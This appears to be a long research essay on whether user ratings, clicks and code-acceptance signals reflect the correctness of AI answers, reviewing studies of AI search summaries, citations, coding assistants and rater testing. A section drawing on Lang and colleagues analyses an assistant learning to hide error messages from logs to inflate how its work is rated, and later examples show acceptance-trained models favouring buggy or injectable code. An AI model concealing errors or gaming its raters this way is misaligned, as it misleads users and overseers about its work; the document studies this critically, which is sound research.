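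Vasconcelos and colleagues also measured how much people would pay to avoid effort. Participants gave up some of their potential earnings for the AI's help on a harder task, or for explanations that were easier to understand. The researchers conclude that overreliance is at least partly a strategic choice.

This may help explain why sources reduced reliance on wrong answers in Kim and colleagues' experiment, while explanations did not. An explanation can be convincing without making the answer any easier to check, whereas a source gives the user somewhere to look. The two experiments used different tasks, though, so this is only a plausible reading. The bonuses also make it less certain that the results apply to ordinary use, since people who use a chatbot at home are seldom paid for catching its mistakes.

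### When users see only part of what happened

Sometimes a user can't catch an error even with effort, because they can't see the information that would reveal it. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give the example of ChatGPT reading web pages that the user never sees. The user can still give the answer a thumbs-up, which may then be used in training.

Lang and colleagues work out mathematically what happens when a developer trains a model on feedback like this. Their rater sees some of what the AI system did, forms a belief about the rest, and estimates how good the result was on average across the possibilities. When comparing two results, A and B, the rater chooses A with probability

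P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(V_A − V_B)))

where V_A and V_B are the rater's estimates and *β* measures how consistently the rater picks the one with the higher estimate. Real people are less orderly than this, but Lang and colleagues regard the assumption as optimistic and expect the problems to be at least as bad in practice.

One of their examples is an AI assistant that installs software. The rater sees only a log, and the assistant can keep error messages out of the log. The numbers that follow are invented. The installation succeeds half the time. A success is worth 10 to the user and a visible failure −4. A hidden failure is worse, at −6, because the user doesn't know that anything needs fixing. Skipping the installation is worth 0. If the log doesn't mention the software, the rater thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant hid a failure and a 90% chance that it skipped the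 installation, and so values the log at −0.6.

| What the assistant does | Real average value | Average value as the rater sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Skips the installation | 0 | −0.6 |
| Installs and shows errors | 3 | 3 |
| Installs and hides errors | 2 | 4.7 |

Training on this rater's choices would teach the assistant to hide its errors, although showing them is better for the user. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, meaning that the rater overestimates the assistant's work by more than before and the assistant scores better as a result. The assistant doesn't have to intend to deceive. With these numbers, hiding errors stops improving its score only when the rater thinks at least two-thirds of such logs hide a failure.

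A rater can also be too suspicious. In a second example from the paper, a successful installation normally leaves the log empty, but the assistant can choose to record every step. Suppose a success with an empty log is worth 10, and a success with a long log, which is tiresome to read, is worth 8. If the rater thinks there is only a 50% chance that an empty log means success, and otherwise assumes that the assistant did nothing, which is worth 0, the rater values an empty log at 5. The assistant therefore learns to produce the long log. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*, because the assistant gives up some real value to keep the rater from underestimating its work. A rater who trusts empty logs too much can instead teach the assistant to skip the job, since doing nothing also leaves the log empty and never produces an error message.

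They prove that, in their model, if training on such feedback leads to a worse policy than the best one available, the result must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. A policy is the assistant's way of choosing what to do, and the proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log. The average value the rater sees minus the real average value equals the rater's average overestimate minus the average underestimate. This difference is larger for a policy that looks better than the best one but is really worse, so the rater must overestimate that policy more, underestimate it less, or both.

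### Recovering what the rater wants

If the rater sees everything, the developer can avoid this problem. With unlimited comparisons, the developer can work out the difference in value between any two results from how often the rater chooses each one. These differences determine all the values except for an added constant, which doesn't affect which policy is best.

When the rater sees only part of what happened, standard RLHF goes wrong because it treats the rater's estimates as the real values. A developer who knew exactly what the rater believed on seeing each log could sometimes correct for this. Lang and colleagues show that, in the example with the long log, the rater's choices would then be enough to work out what the rater really wants.

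Ratings aren't enough in the example with hidden errors, because a successful installation produces the same log whether error messages are on or off. Suppose a rater who sees a successful log thinks both settings are equally likely and values the log at 10. Success could be worth 10 under either setting, or 0 with messages on and 20 with them off. Both possibilities average 10, so no number of further ratings could distinguish them. If the developer settled on the second possibility, the assistant would learn to switch error messages off.

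Ambiguity remains when the real values could change without changing any of the rater's averages. Lang and colleagues write the set of such changes as ker **B** ∩ im **Γ**, where the matrix **B** contains the rater's beliefs and **Γ** converts rewards for individual states into totals for whole sequences of events. Ratings determine the objective, up to a constant, only if this set contains nothing but zero.

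They tried the correction on a simulated rater in four cases where standard training had failed. It found the best policy in three, though they attributed one success to luck because the theory predicted that ambiguity would remain. They also showed that without ambiguity, small mistakes about the rater's beliefs cause only small mistakes about the objective. Applying this to real users would be much harder, since people have different beliefs and don't keep track of every possible state of a computer. A more practical option they mention is to combine many cheap ratings with a few expensive ones from people who can see everything.

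### What a quick check can catch

Users usually have time to check only part of an answer. Suppose a report makes 40 factual claims, of which four are wrong. At three minutes per claim, checking them all would take two hours. A user who checks five at random spends fifteen minutes and has a 43% chance of finding at least one error. If all five are right, the user may approve the whole report with more confidence than the check justifies.

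The table lists answers roughly in order of how much effort a full check takes, from least to most. The times are rough estimates for an ordinary user. A full check means doing whatever would settle whether the answer is correct, so the last column shows what is possible in principle, while the quick check covers what a user can do with little effort.

| Answer | Quick check | What it reveals | What it misses | Full check |
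|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Redo the sum on a calculator (under a minute) | Slips in the calculation | A wrong formula, or wrong figures to start with | Confirm the method and every input |
| A single fact | Look it up in one good source (1–2 minutes) | A wrong name, date or number | Errors in the source, or changes since its publication | Compare original or official records |
| Running code | Try it on a few typical inputs (a few minutes) | Crashes and obviously wrong results | Unusual inputs and security flaws | Thorough tests and expert review |
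| A long report | Check a few claims against sources (15 minutes) | Some false claims and invented references | Errors elsewhere, important omissions and weak reasoning | Check every claim and search for missing evidence |
| Medical advice | Compare it with a health service's website (10 minutes) | Conflict with standard advice | Whether it suits this patient | Examination by a doctor, and sometimes follow-up; even recovery may not show that the advice was right |
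| A forecast | Check its starting figures and assumptions (10 minutes) | Wrong data and impossible assumptions | Whether the event will happen | Wait for the outcome; to judge a stated probability, score many similar forecasts |

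## Facts and sums: whether users do the checking

Ratings should track correctness best for questions with one right answer that anyone can look up or work out in a minute or two, such as when a bridge opened or what 14 tickets at €23.50 cost. But most people don't check, and many who open a source still keep the wrong answer.

### How often people open a source

Google puts AI Overviews, short AI-written summaries with links to sources, above many of its search results. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) tracked the browsing of 900 American adults through March 2025. People clicked on a source cited in the summary in 1% of visits to results pages with a summary. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

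The 1% figure probably misses some clicks, because the researchers counted only the next page visited and only the first three links in each summary. People can also check a summary by opening an ordinary result, and including those clicks would bring the total to 9%. That total also counts people who clicked to shop or read further, but it leaves out anyone who checked by running another search.

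*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the same data, found that people still clicked less on pages with summaries after allowing for the wording of the search and each person's habits. The study was observational, so it can't show that the summaries caused the drop.

In the EY survey, fewer than a third of users said they regularly verify AI content. That is compatible with the browsing data, because someone who checks one answer a week may well call that regular.

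The 308 participants in an experiment by Kim and colleagues opened sources much more often, for 26% of the answers that had them. The researchers had asked them not to do their own searches, so the links were their only way to look anything up. The 45 participants who opened a source every time accounted for 57% of the answers checked, while 189 never opened one. The ratings from those 45 would be more useful than everyone else's if a developer could identify them.

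*AI Versus Accuracy?* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) describes interviews with 20 people, all of whom preferred getting news from AI to going directly to a publisher. They knew the answers weren't perfect but found them convenient. Some scanned the citations for names such as CNN, often without clicking, and trusted the answer because they trusted the outlet. Participants still turned to established outlets for high-stakes stories, as the cost-benefit model of checking would predict. Twenty people can't represent all news readers, but their reasons show why a return visit is weak evidence that the last answer was right.

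### How often the summaries are wrong

Users can sensibly skip checking an answer that is very likely to be right. Oumi, a company that sells tools for building AI models, tested AI Overviews at the request of the New York Times. It used SimpleQA, a set of more than 4,000 difficult factual questions with known answers. In early 2026, about 91% of the overviews it could assess gave the right answer, but only 39% both gave the right answer and had sources that supported every claim.

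Oumi had run the same test in late 2025, before Google upgraded the model behind the summaries. Accuracy improved between the two rounds, but The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the share of correct answers readers couldn't verify through the linked sources rose from 37% to 56%.

Google objected that SimpleQA's questions don't reflect what people search for and that the test contains errors. Oumi replied that correcting the test changes the scores of Google's models by no more than about three percentage points. Oumi's method is a better reason for caution. Oumi compared claims only with the passages that Google's links pointed to, so support elsewhere on a page didn't count. AI models did the grading, and people checked only a small sample of it.

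In a larger audit, researchers at Washington University in St. Louis ran 55,393 searches on trending topics in March and April 2026 and split the resulting summaries into 98,020 checkable claims (WashU, 2026). The cited pages supported about 89% of the claims and contradicted 4%. The researchers couldn't find the other 7% in the text they had collected. They regard the combined 11% as an upper limit, partly because they couldn't collect everything from sites such as Reddit and YouTube. The audit measured support rather than truth, so an unsupported claim may be true and a supported one may repeat its source's mistake.

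The summaries averaged about 13 claims and eight sources each, so checking a whole summary takes much longer than looking up a single fact. Only 42% of the summaries had support for every claim.

Suppose people open a source for 1% of wrong answers, as they do for answers in general, and doing so always reveals the error. They would catch one wrong answer in a hundred by checking, plus any they recognised from what they already knew.

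### What explanations and sources do to ratings

Kim and colleagues' experiment comes close to directly testing whether ratings track correctness. Each participant answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, with help from a fictional chatbot called Theta. The researchers prepared Theta's answers with real AI systems and made half of them wrong, without telling participants how many were wrong. Some answers came with a one-paragraph explanation, some with three links, some with both and some with neither. Participants then gave their own answer and rated how well Theta justified its answer, from 1 to 7.

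The likelihood ratios in the table treat agreeing with Theta as an approval.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Likelihood ratio | Rating when right | Rating when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | 0.86 | 2.58 | 2.81 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 0.94 | 5.52 | 5.51 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 1.08 | 4.45 | 3.90 |
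| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 1.04 | 5.99 | 5.44 |

None of these ratios is far from 1, so a person's agreement with Theta is very weak evidence of whether Theta was right. Without sources, people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones, probably because the researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. People would presumably do better on easier questions.

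Adding an explanation to a bare answer raised the rating by almost three points, whether the answer was right or wrong. Only when there were sources did right answers get clearly higher ratings, by about half a point. Even then, a wrong answer with both an explanation and sources scored a point higher than a right answer with sources alone. Someone using these ratings to compare two chatbots would mostly learn which one explained itself. (Participants were rating the justification, though, and might have answered differently if asked whether Theta was right.)

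Sources helped people catch errors. People rejected 22% of wrong answers when they saw only the answer, and 32% when it came with sources. Adding an explanation to the sources lowered this to 23%, and with an explanation but no sources, people rejected only 17%.

People rejected 37% of wrong answers when they opened a source, and 24% when they had sources but didn't open any. Careful people clicking more may explain part of that gap. People who opened a source still gave the wrong answer in the other 63% of cases, even though the sources were real, relevant and generally accurate.

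### Votes for citations that don't support the claim

Real citations are often worse than the ones in that experiment. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected more than 12,000 votes from people comparing pairs of answers from AI systems that search the web. Voters tended to prefer answers with more citations. For about 800 conversations, the researchers had a language model label whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. Irrelevant citations (regression coefficient 0.27) predicted votes almost as strongly as supporting ones (0.29). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect on votes.

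These are correlations, and the labels came from an AI, so they don't prove that irrelevant links won any votes. But the result makes sense if few voters opened the links. Training a model on such votes would reward it almost as much for adding any link as for finding a good one.

Miroyan and colleagues compared a model that could search the web with the same model without search, and hid the citations. Votes split almost evenly overall, but voters preferred the version with search for factual lookups. Since they couldn't see the citations, they must have been responding to the answers themselves. The researchers suggest that voters liked the precise dates, names and figures. That would be an encouraging sign that votes track correctness if those details were right, but the comparison didn't test whether they were.

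Factual lookups made up 19% of requests on the site. Even if people voted perfectly on them, an overall ranking would depend mostly on how people judged other kinds of answer.

### Highlighting doubtful figures

In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) asked 90 people to look up facts and do a little arithmetic to work out which of two cars had more cargo space for its length. Some used an ordinary search engine and others used a tool built on GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. In four routine comparisons, both groups chose correctly more than 90% of the time, and the AI users took about half as long.

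The researchers had picked a fifth comparison that the AI tended to get wrong by giving one car's cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down. Only 47% of the AI users chose the right car, compared with 93% of the search engine users. The wrong figure was suspiciously small for a large car, but nobody who received it asked about it again. The AI users who chose correctly had received the right figure, often because they had worded their question differently.

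Afterwards, people rated their experience with the AI tool at 4.41 out of 5, compared with 3.10 for the search engine. Much of that difference is fair, since the tool was faster and did well on four tasks out of five. More worryingly, the two groups gave similar ratings for reliability, although the AI had just misled about half of its users.

In a second experiment with 120 people, the researchers highlighted figures in red when the model had assigned those figures a probability of 50% or less. On the task with the wrong figure, 53% of people who saw the red highlighting chose the right car, compared with 26% of those who saw plain text. When the higher-probability figures were also marked in green, 58% chose the right car.

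The highlighting worked mainly by getting people to ask again. Among people whose first question asked for the whole comparison, 15 of 31 with highlighting followed up when the answer was wrong, compared with 5 of 24 on the previous task, when the answer was right. With plain text, 2 of 19 followed up on each task.

The researchers set up favourable conditions in which the model was unsure of the wrong figures and a second question returned the right ones. In a real product, a model can be confident and wrong, and green highlighting would make the wrong figure look more reliable. The models are also very old, so we can infer little about current tools from their error rates.

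People didn't rate the experience higher with highlighting. The average score was 4.2 with plain text, 3.9 with red highlighting and 3.7 with both colours, although these differences weren't statistically significant. A developer who relied on satisfaction scores would have had no reason to adopt a feature that doubled the share of correct decisions.

### Errors in sums and reasoning

People can miss an error even when the answer contains everything they need to find it. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, Theta wrongly answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Its explanation gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, which makes the share roughly half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves like this. People rejected 30% of those answers, compared with 17% of the wrong answers whose explanations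 were consistent. The contradictions helped, but most people still agreed with these answers.

Before that experiment, the same researchers watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer one maths question and two factual questions each. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and people rejected it in only four of them. These counts combine maths and factual questions, and they are far too small to give a reliable rate. One question asked how many grains of rice would go on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square. ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong, an error that redoing the doubling on a calculator would not have revealed. One participant accepted the answer at first and noticed the mistake only after checking sources.

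The participants then tried the same questions again with follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT to explain its answer step by step or telling it that it was wrong. They changed their answer in only 3 of 47 cases, while their confidence rose in 19 and fell in 8.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn to distrust an AI that keeps making mistakes. Participants answered 30 questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with an AI that argued for an assigned answer. Depending on the group, the AI was right in all, half or none of the first four conversations.

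When the researchers revealed the correct answer after each conversation, people quickly learned whether to trust the AI. An AI that had been right persuaded them 67% of the time, compared with 21% for one that had been wrong. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the researchers concluded that the AI's record made no difference. Trust started high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes.

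This counts against the hope that regular users will form a fair opinion of a product without checking its answers, though five conversations are few compared with months of use. The questions were also hard, and participants weren't allowed to look anything up, so the experiment tested whether people could recognise errors unaided. Users at home can look up answers, but those who don't will seldom be told the right one afterwards.

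## Code suggestions: whether acceptance means the code is right and secure

Programmers can test an AI's answer by running it, which often takes seconds and can be a better check than consulting a source. But code suggestions are usually rated by whether programmers accept them, and programmers normally do that before running the code. What they do with the code afterwards is better evidence of whether it was right.

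### From suggestion to finished code

Say a programmer at an online shop starts writing a function to average a product's review scores. The coding assistant suggests a line that adds up the scores and divides by the number of reviews. The programmer accepts it, opens a product page, sees an average of 4.2 and moves on. Two weeks later, the shop lists a product with no reviews, and the page crashes because the function divides by zero.

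The programmer accepted this code, ran it successfully and kept it for two weeks. A company that treated any of these actions as a rating would have counted the suggestion as a success. Still, each step after acceptance gives the programmer another chance to find an error.

| Step | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Display | The tool expected the suggestion to be welcome | Whether the code works |
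| Acceptance | The code looked useful at a glance | Errors that take more than a few seconds to see |
| Running | Crashes and wrong results on the inputs tried | Unusual inputs and most security flaws |
| Editing | Which parts the programmer wanted to change | Errors nobody noticed, and whether a change fixed an error or suited a taste |
| Retention | Nobody has yet found a reason to remove the code | Errors that haven't caused trouble so far |

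Acceptance is most informative for short completions. A programmer halfway through a line usually knows how it should end and can recognise the right ending. A suggested 40-line function is harder to judge, because the programmer has to read it closely to learn how it handles an empty list or a negative price.

### Choosing between two completions

*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) turned acceptance into a pairwise vote. Its free extension for the code editor VS Code showed programmers two completions from different models, one above the other. They pressed Tab to accept the top one or Shift+Tab to accept the bottom one, and either choice counted as a vote. Over three months, 1,642 users cast 11,604 votes on ten models. The extension served more than 4.5 million suggestions in that time, or nearly 400 for every vote.

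The extension shuffled the order of the two completions and showed them only when both were ready, so a model couldn't win a vote by being on top or by being faster. The median vote came seven seconds after the completions appeared, which Chi and colleagues take as a sign that users considered both. Users could compare two short pieces of code in that time but could hardly test them.

The researchers ranked the models by votes and compared this ranking with others. A rank correlation of 1 means two rankings have the same order, and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.62 with the ranking from coding votes on Chatbot Arena and 0.48 with the ranking from all votes there. It was 0.10, −0.10 and −0.15 with the rankings from three benchmarks, which score models' answers to fixed problems.

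One reading is that the votes don't track correctness. People who choose in seven seconds may prefer code that looks tidy or familiar, whether or not it works. The agreement with Chatbot Arena doesn't count against this reading, because both groups of voters could share the same tastes and overlook the same errors.

Chi and colleagues favour the other reading, that the benchmarks don't reflect real work. Benchmarks rely heavily on problems from interviews and coding competitions, but such problems made up only 18% of the work in Copilot Arena. Users wrote in 103 programming languages and often wanted code to fit into the middle of an existing file. The type of task also changed which models they preferred. The win rate shifted by more than about 17 percentage points between website work and algorithm problems in 14 of the 45 possible pairings of models, but it shifted that much between Python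 and other languages in only three. If models differ this much by task, a benchmark of competition problems would give different results from the votes even if every voter had chosen the better code.

Chi and colleagues add that users can vote for code that is slightly wrong but still useful, whereas such code usually fails a benchmark. This is a fair defence of votes as a measure of usefulness, but it also means that votes measure something other than correctness.

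The correlations are too imprecise to be strong evidence either way. With ten models, a rough 95% interval for the correlation of 0.62 runs from about 0 to 0.9, and for the correlation of 0.10 it runs from about −0.6 to 0.7. Five of the models were also close together in the voting, so their order could easily have been different. To decide between the two readings, someone would have to test the completions and measure how often users chose the working one when only one worked.

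### Fewer accepted suggestions, faster work

An older experiment, *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024), did measure whether people ended up with working code. It gave 243 people, mostly computer science students, 35 minutes to complete as many short programming tasks as they could. Each person had help from one of seven models or from none. A task counted as complete only when the code passed hidden tests, so the time per task shows how quickly people produced working code.

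The table compares the three groups of models that the researchers tested as autocomplete. The task times also include people who used a chat version of the same model, but the acceptance rates are for autocomplete only. People without AI help took 400 seconds per task on average.

| Model | Change in time per task | Suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 78 seconds faster | 15% |
| CodeLlama-34b | 64 seconds faster | 5% |
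| CodeLlama-7b | 10 seconds slower | 9% |

CodeLlama-34b seems to have saved programmers time, while the smaller CodeLlama-7b saved them none. Yet programmers accepted the 34b model's suggestions less often and rated it less helpful. Neither its time saving (p = 0.12) nor its lower acceptance rate (p = 0.19) was statistically significant, so the reversal may be due to chance. Programmers accepted suggestions most often from GPT-3.5, which also saved them the most time. Mozannar and colleagues conclude that programmers' preferences don't line up with their performance, but that is a broad conclusion to draw from three models.

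The participants' comments suggest how a useful model could have a low acceptance rate. Of the comments about CodeLlama-34b's completions, 54% were complaints that it lacked context, compared with 32% for the 7b model and 28% for GPT-3.5. Some suggestions were in the wrong programming language. Programmers can reject those at a glance, so a model could make many useless suggestions and still save time overall with a few good ones.

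### Predicting acceptance without looking at the code

Whether a programmer accepts a suggestion also depends on the programmer. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, analysed about 66,000 suggestions that 113 developers at a large technology company received over six months. Accepted and rejected suggestions did not differ significantly in length or in similarity to the code above them, but accepted ones tended to go to developers and projects with a record of accepting suggestions.

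The researchers then trained a small neural network to predict acceptance from 12 features. These describe the developer's recent history, the project and the version of the code editor, but none describes the suggestion on the screen. On a test set with equal numbers of accepted and rejected suggestions, the network was right 92% of the time. (On the full test set it was right 97% of the time, but the published figures imply that developers rejected about 90% of those suggestions, so always predicting rejection would also have done well.)

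Removing the editor's version, the most useful feature, lowered accuracy on the balanced test set by 9.6 percentage points. The company said that newer editor versions tended to come with newer versions of the AI model, so this feature may partly reflect the quality of the code. Developers accepted fewer suggestions in newer versions. The company's explanation was that the model was trained on older code and became outdated as programming libraries changed. If that explanation is right, acceptance tracked a decline in correctness.

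The developer's past acceptance rate also mattered, and removing it lowered the score by 3.9 points. Some developers may accept suggestions more readily, or they may do work that the model is good at. Jiang and colleagues didn't measure correctness, so their data can't separate these explanations. Either way, if two teams use different assistants, a difference in their acceptance rates may reflect the teams more than the assistants. Assigning the assistants to developers at random would avoid this problem.

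### How Cursor trains on accepts and rejects

*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) explains how the code editor Cursor uses acceptance of suggestions to train its completion model, Tab. Tab runs whenever a user types a character or moves the cursor, and handles more than 400 million requests a day. It predicts what the user will do next. Cursor wants it to show nothing when it can't make a good guess, because bad suggestions are distracting.

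As in RLHF, training adjusts the model to earn higher rewards, but here the rewards come straight from users' accepts and rejects. In a simplified example, the reward is 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

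This is positive only when *p* is above 25%, so the model learns to make no suggestion below that threshold. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the suggestion's size and the chance to make further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

The method needs users' reactions to the current model's suggestions, so the existing data are out of date after each update. Cursor releases each new version to users and collects their reactions for the next round of training. Release and collection together take an hour and a half to two hours.

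The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted a 28% higher share of them. For the same number of requests, the number of accepted suggestions therefore rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). Users got roughly as many suggestions they wanted with fewer interruptions, which is an improvement. But someone who saw only the 28% might think the model had become much better at writing code.

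A company can also raise its acceptance rate without changing the model or the code it generates, by hiding suggestions that users would have rejected. Jackson and colleagues cite an outside analysis from 2022 that found such a filter in GitHub Copilot, a widely used coding assistant. The filter scored each possible suggestion using 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and hid those that scored below 15%. Jiang and colleagues propose their own predictor for the same purpose.

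The reward described above includes no test of whether the code works. Suppose a familiar-looking suggestion with a hidden bug has a 60% chance of acceptance, while a correct but unusual one has a 20% chance. Their expected rewards are 0.35 and −0.05, so training would teach the model to show the buggy suggestion and withhold the correct one. This matters little when programmers can see at a glance whether a line is right, but more for longer suggestions, where they can miss errors and accept the code anyway.

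### Counting the code that stays

Mozannar and colleagues call the acceptance rate "myopic". Programmers often accept a suggestion to see it in the editor's normal colours, then delete it or put off checking it. The researchers therefore measured how often accepted code stayed unchanged after 15, 30 and 60 seconds. Suggestions from GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama-34b stayed unchanged more often than those from CodeLlama-7b, a pattern that fits the time savings better than acceptance rates do. However, with only three models, CodeLlama-7b had a one-in-three chance of coming last on any measure by luck.

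Suppose programmers see 100 suggestions from each of two models. They accept nine of the first model's suggestions and keep three, and they accept five of the second model's and keep four. The first model has the higher acceptance rate, but more of the second model's suggestions remain in the code.

GitHub, which makes Copilot, now reports how much accepted code users keep, alongside how often they accept suggestions. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that a new completion model led to 20% more "accepted and retained characters" and a 12% higher acceptance rate. The count of retained characters excludes suggestions that users accept and soon delete, and it gives a whole function more weight than a closing bracket.

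The new figure combines several changes, though. If Copilot showed the same number of suggestions as before, each accepted one left about 7% more characters in place (1.20 ÷ 1.12 = 1.07). Users may have deleted less, or the suggestions may have been longer. The new model also produced text three times as fast, which may have helped raise the acceptance rate. Copilot Arena's users voted less often when they waited longer for completions, although Jiang and colleagues found no significant link between acceptance and the time an individual suggestion took.

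How long the code survives also matters, because 60 seconds is usually enough to show that the programmer didn't immediately change their mind, while code that survives for a month may have gone through tests, a colleague's review and some real use. Even then, programmers can delete correct code because a customer no longer wants the feature, and faulty code can stay in a file that nobody opens. A strict measure such as Mozannar and colleagues' also counts renaming a variable as a failure, although the code works just as well.

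Edits can show where the problems are, but they don't seem to affect later acceptance much. Jiang and colleagues measured how often developers changed suggestions they had accepted, and by how many characters. Neither measure differed significantly between accepted and rejected suggestions, so developers who often edited accepted code apparently kept accepting suggestions about as readily as others. Many of those edits may have been small adjustments rather than corrections, which would make this reasonable.

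### Reading an answer and running it

Programmers also ask chatbots questions, and judging the answers often means reading an explanation as well as code. Kabir, Kou and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, examined ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help one another. They found that 52% of the answers contained incorrect information. Participants in a user study overlooked the misinformation 39% of the time. Evaluators in Wen and colleagues' programming task accepted wrong programs at roughly similar rates.

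These figures offer some support for ratings, because participants preferred ChatGPT's answers only 35% of the time and noticed the misinformation more often than they missed it. When they did prefer ChatGPT, it was for its thoroughness and well-written language, neither of which makes an answer right. The 52% figure is for a 2023 model and shouldn't be applied to current ones.

Running the code should help users judge it, since a crash is hard to overlook. Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) built *BigCodeArena*, a website that runs the code from two anonymous models and shows the results side by side. Users can click through the web pages, play the games and edit the code before they vote. The researchers advertised the site to open-source communities and recruited 15 volunteers with programming experience. They kept 4,731 votes from conversations in which the user had made at least two requests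 and the code had run.

They then asked 15 AI judges to predict these votes, first from the conversation and code alone and then with the results of running the code, such as screenshots and error messages. Thirteen of the judges agreed with the voters more often when they had the results. GPT-4o's agreement rose from 54.6% to 63.8%, where random guessing among the three possible verdicts would give about 33%. The other two judges agreed with the voters less often, and InternVL3-78B's agreement fell from 57.3% to 46.8%.

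Zhuo and colleagues argue that people need to see code run to judge it reliably. This is plausible, but the AI judges' improvement doesn't prove it. The voters had seen the results, so a judge with the same information should predict their votes better even if the voters were just choosing the prettier web page. The study had no group that voted without running the code. To find out whether running it makes people more accurate, researchers would need to add such a group and check both groups' choices against gold labels.

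A separate check supports the votes more directly. Two experts, each with more than five years of programming experience, ran the code from 470 of the conversations and chose the better answer without seeing the original votes. One agreed with the voters 80.4% of the time and the other 86.0%, about as often as the experts agreed with each other (83.2%). But the experts also gave preferences rather than judging correctness, and they had at most ten minutes for each comparison, so they and the voters could have missed the same hidden errors.

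Of 5,557 recorded sessions with programs that users could click on or type into, 72% lasted 30 seconds or less, and only 5.5% lasted more than two minutes. Half a minute is long enough to notice a blank page or a button that does nothing, but it may be too short to try the online shop's review function on a product without reviews. Web design and games made up about half of the requests on the site, and much of their quality is visible on the screen, so these votes should track correctness better than votes on something like payroll software would.

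### Insecure code usually runs

Running a program is a poor way to find security flaws, because insecure code normally does what its user wants. Suppose an assistant writes a function that looks up a customer's orders by taking the name the customer types and pasting it into a database command. If the customer types "Garcia", the function returns Garcia's orders. But in an attack called SQL injection, someone can type text that the database will treat as part of the command, and may get everyone's orders. The safe version sends the name separately, so the database never treats it as a command.

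Both versions give the same results for ordinary names, so the programmer could accept either one, run it without trouble and keep it for years. Retention is especially misleading here, because programmers usually remove code because something has gone wrong, and the unsafe version may cause no visible problem until someone attacks it. Even after an attack, the shop may not find out how the data leaked. Security is therefore close to a credence good for anyone who lacks the skill to look for the flaw.

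Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, asked people, some with an AI assistant and some without, to complete several security-related programming tasks. Those with the assistant wrote significantly less secure code but were more likely to believe their code was secure.

In this experiment, the group that rated its code as more secure wrote the less secure code, so comparing the groups by their own ratings would have led to the wrong conclusion. More ratings from similar participants would only have made that conclusion look more certain.

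The assistants in the experiment are several generations old, so its results don't show how often current models write insecure code. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) examines a narrower question, how assistants affect programmers' use of ready-made functions for tasks such as encryption. Safer models would produce fewer flaws but wouldn't help users recognise the ones that remain.

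Training on acceptance could also make code less secure even if no user prefers insecure code. In an invented example, users accept the unsafe version of the order lookup 40% of the time because it is shorter, and the safe version 35% of the time. With the simplified rewards from Cursor's example, the unsafe version receives an average reward of 0.15 and the safe one 0.10. A model trained only on those rewards would learn to suggest the unsafe version. A developer can prevent this by adding a penalty for insecure code to the reward, but needs a way to identify insecure code that doesn't rely on user acceptances.

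Buyers need such a source too. Automatic scanners can easily find many known patterns, including names pasted into database commands. They are worse at finding design mistakes, such as an order page that shows another customer's purchases when someone changes the order number in the web address. Finding those usually takes a person who knows what the program should forbid. That person's verdicts on a random sample of accepted and rejected code would show whether the accepted code was any safer.

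## Judging who the raters are and which errors they can detect

Giving raters answers with known errors and counting how many they catch tests their ability more directly than looking at their job titles or confidence. Neither a job title nor confidence proves that a reviewer can find the security flaws that scanners miss.

### Testing raters with planted errors

Suppose a company runs an AI assistant for tenants and wants to know whether its users can judge legal accuracy. It takes 120 answers that housing lawyers have checked and plants one error in each of 60. It then asks a group of tenants, and a group of other lawyers who haven't seen the answers, to mark the wrong ones. The invented results below are for a typical member of each group.

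| Answers shown | Marked wrong by a tenant | Marked wrong by a lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| 20 with a wrong name or sum | 16 | 18 |
| 20 with an invented court case | 2 | 13 |
| 20 with the wrong legal rule | 3 | 17 |
| 60 correct answers | 6 | 3 |

The tenant catches 21 of the 60 errors (35%) and wrongly rejects 10% of the correct answers. The company needs both figures, because someone who rejected every answer would catch every error.

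The overall 35% is misleading because 16 of the 21 errors caught are wrong names and sums. The tenant rejects 15% of answers that give the wrong legal rule, hardly more than the 10% of correct answers the tenant rejects. If the next version of the assistant made fewer mistakes with names but more with legal rules, tenants' ratings would probably rise.

The lawyers' results help interpret the tenants'. If the lawyers also miss an error, it may be impossible to detect from the answer alone, or the company's answer key may be wrong.

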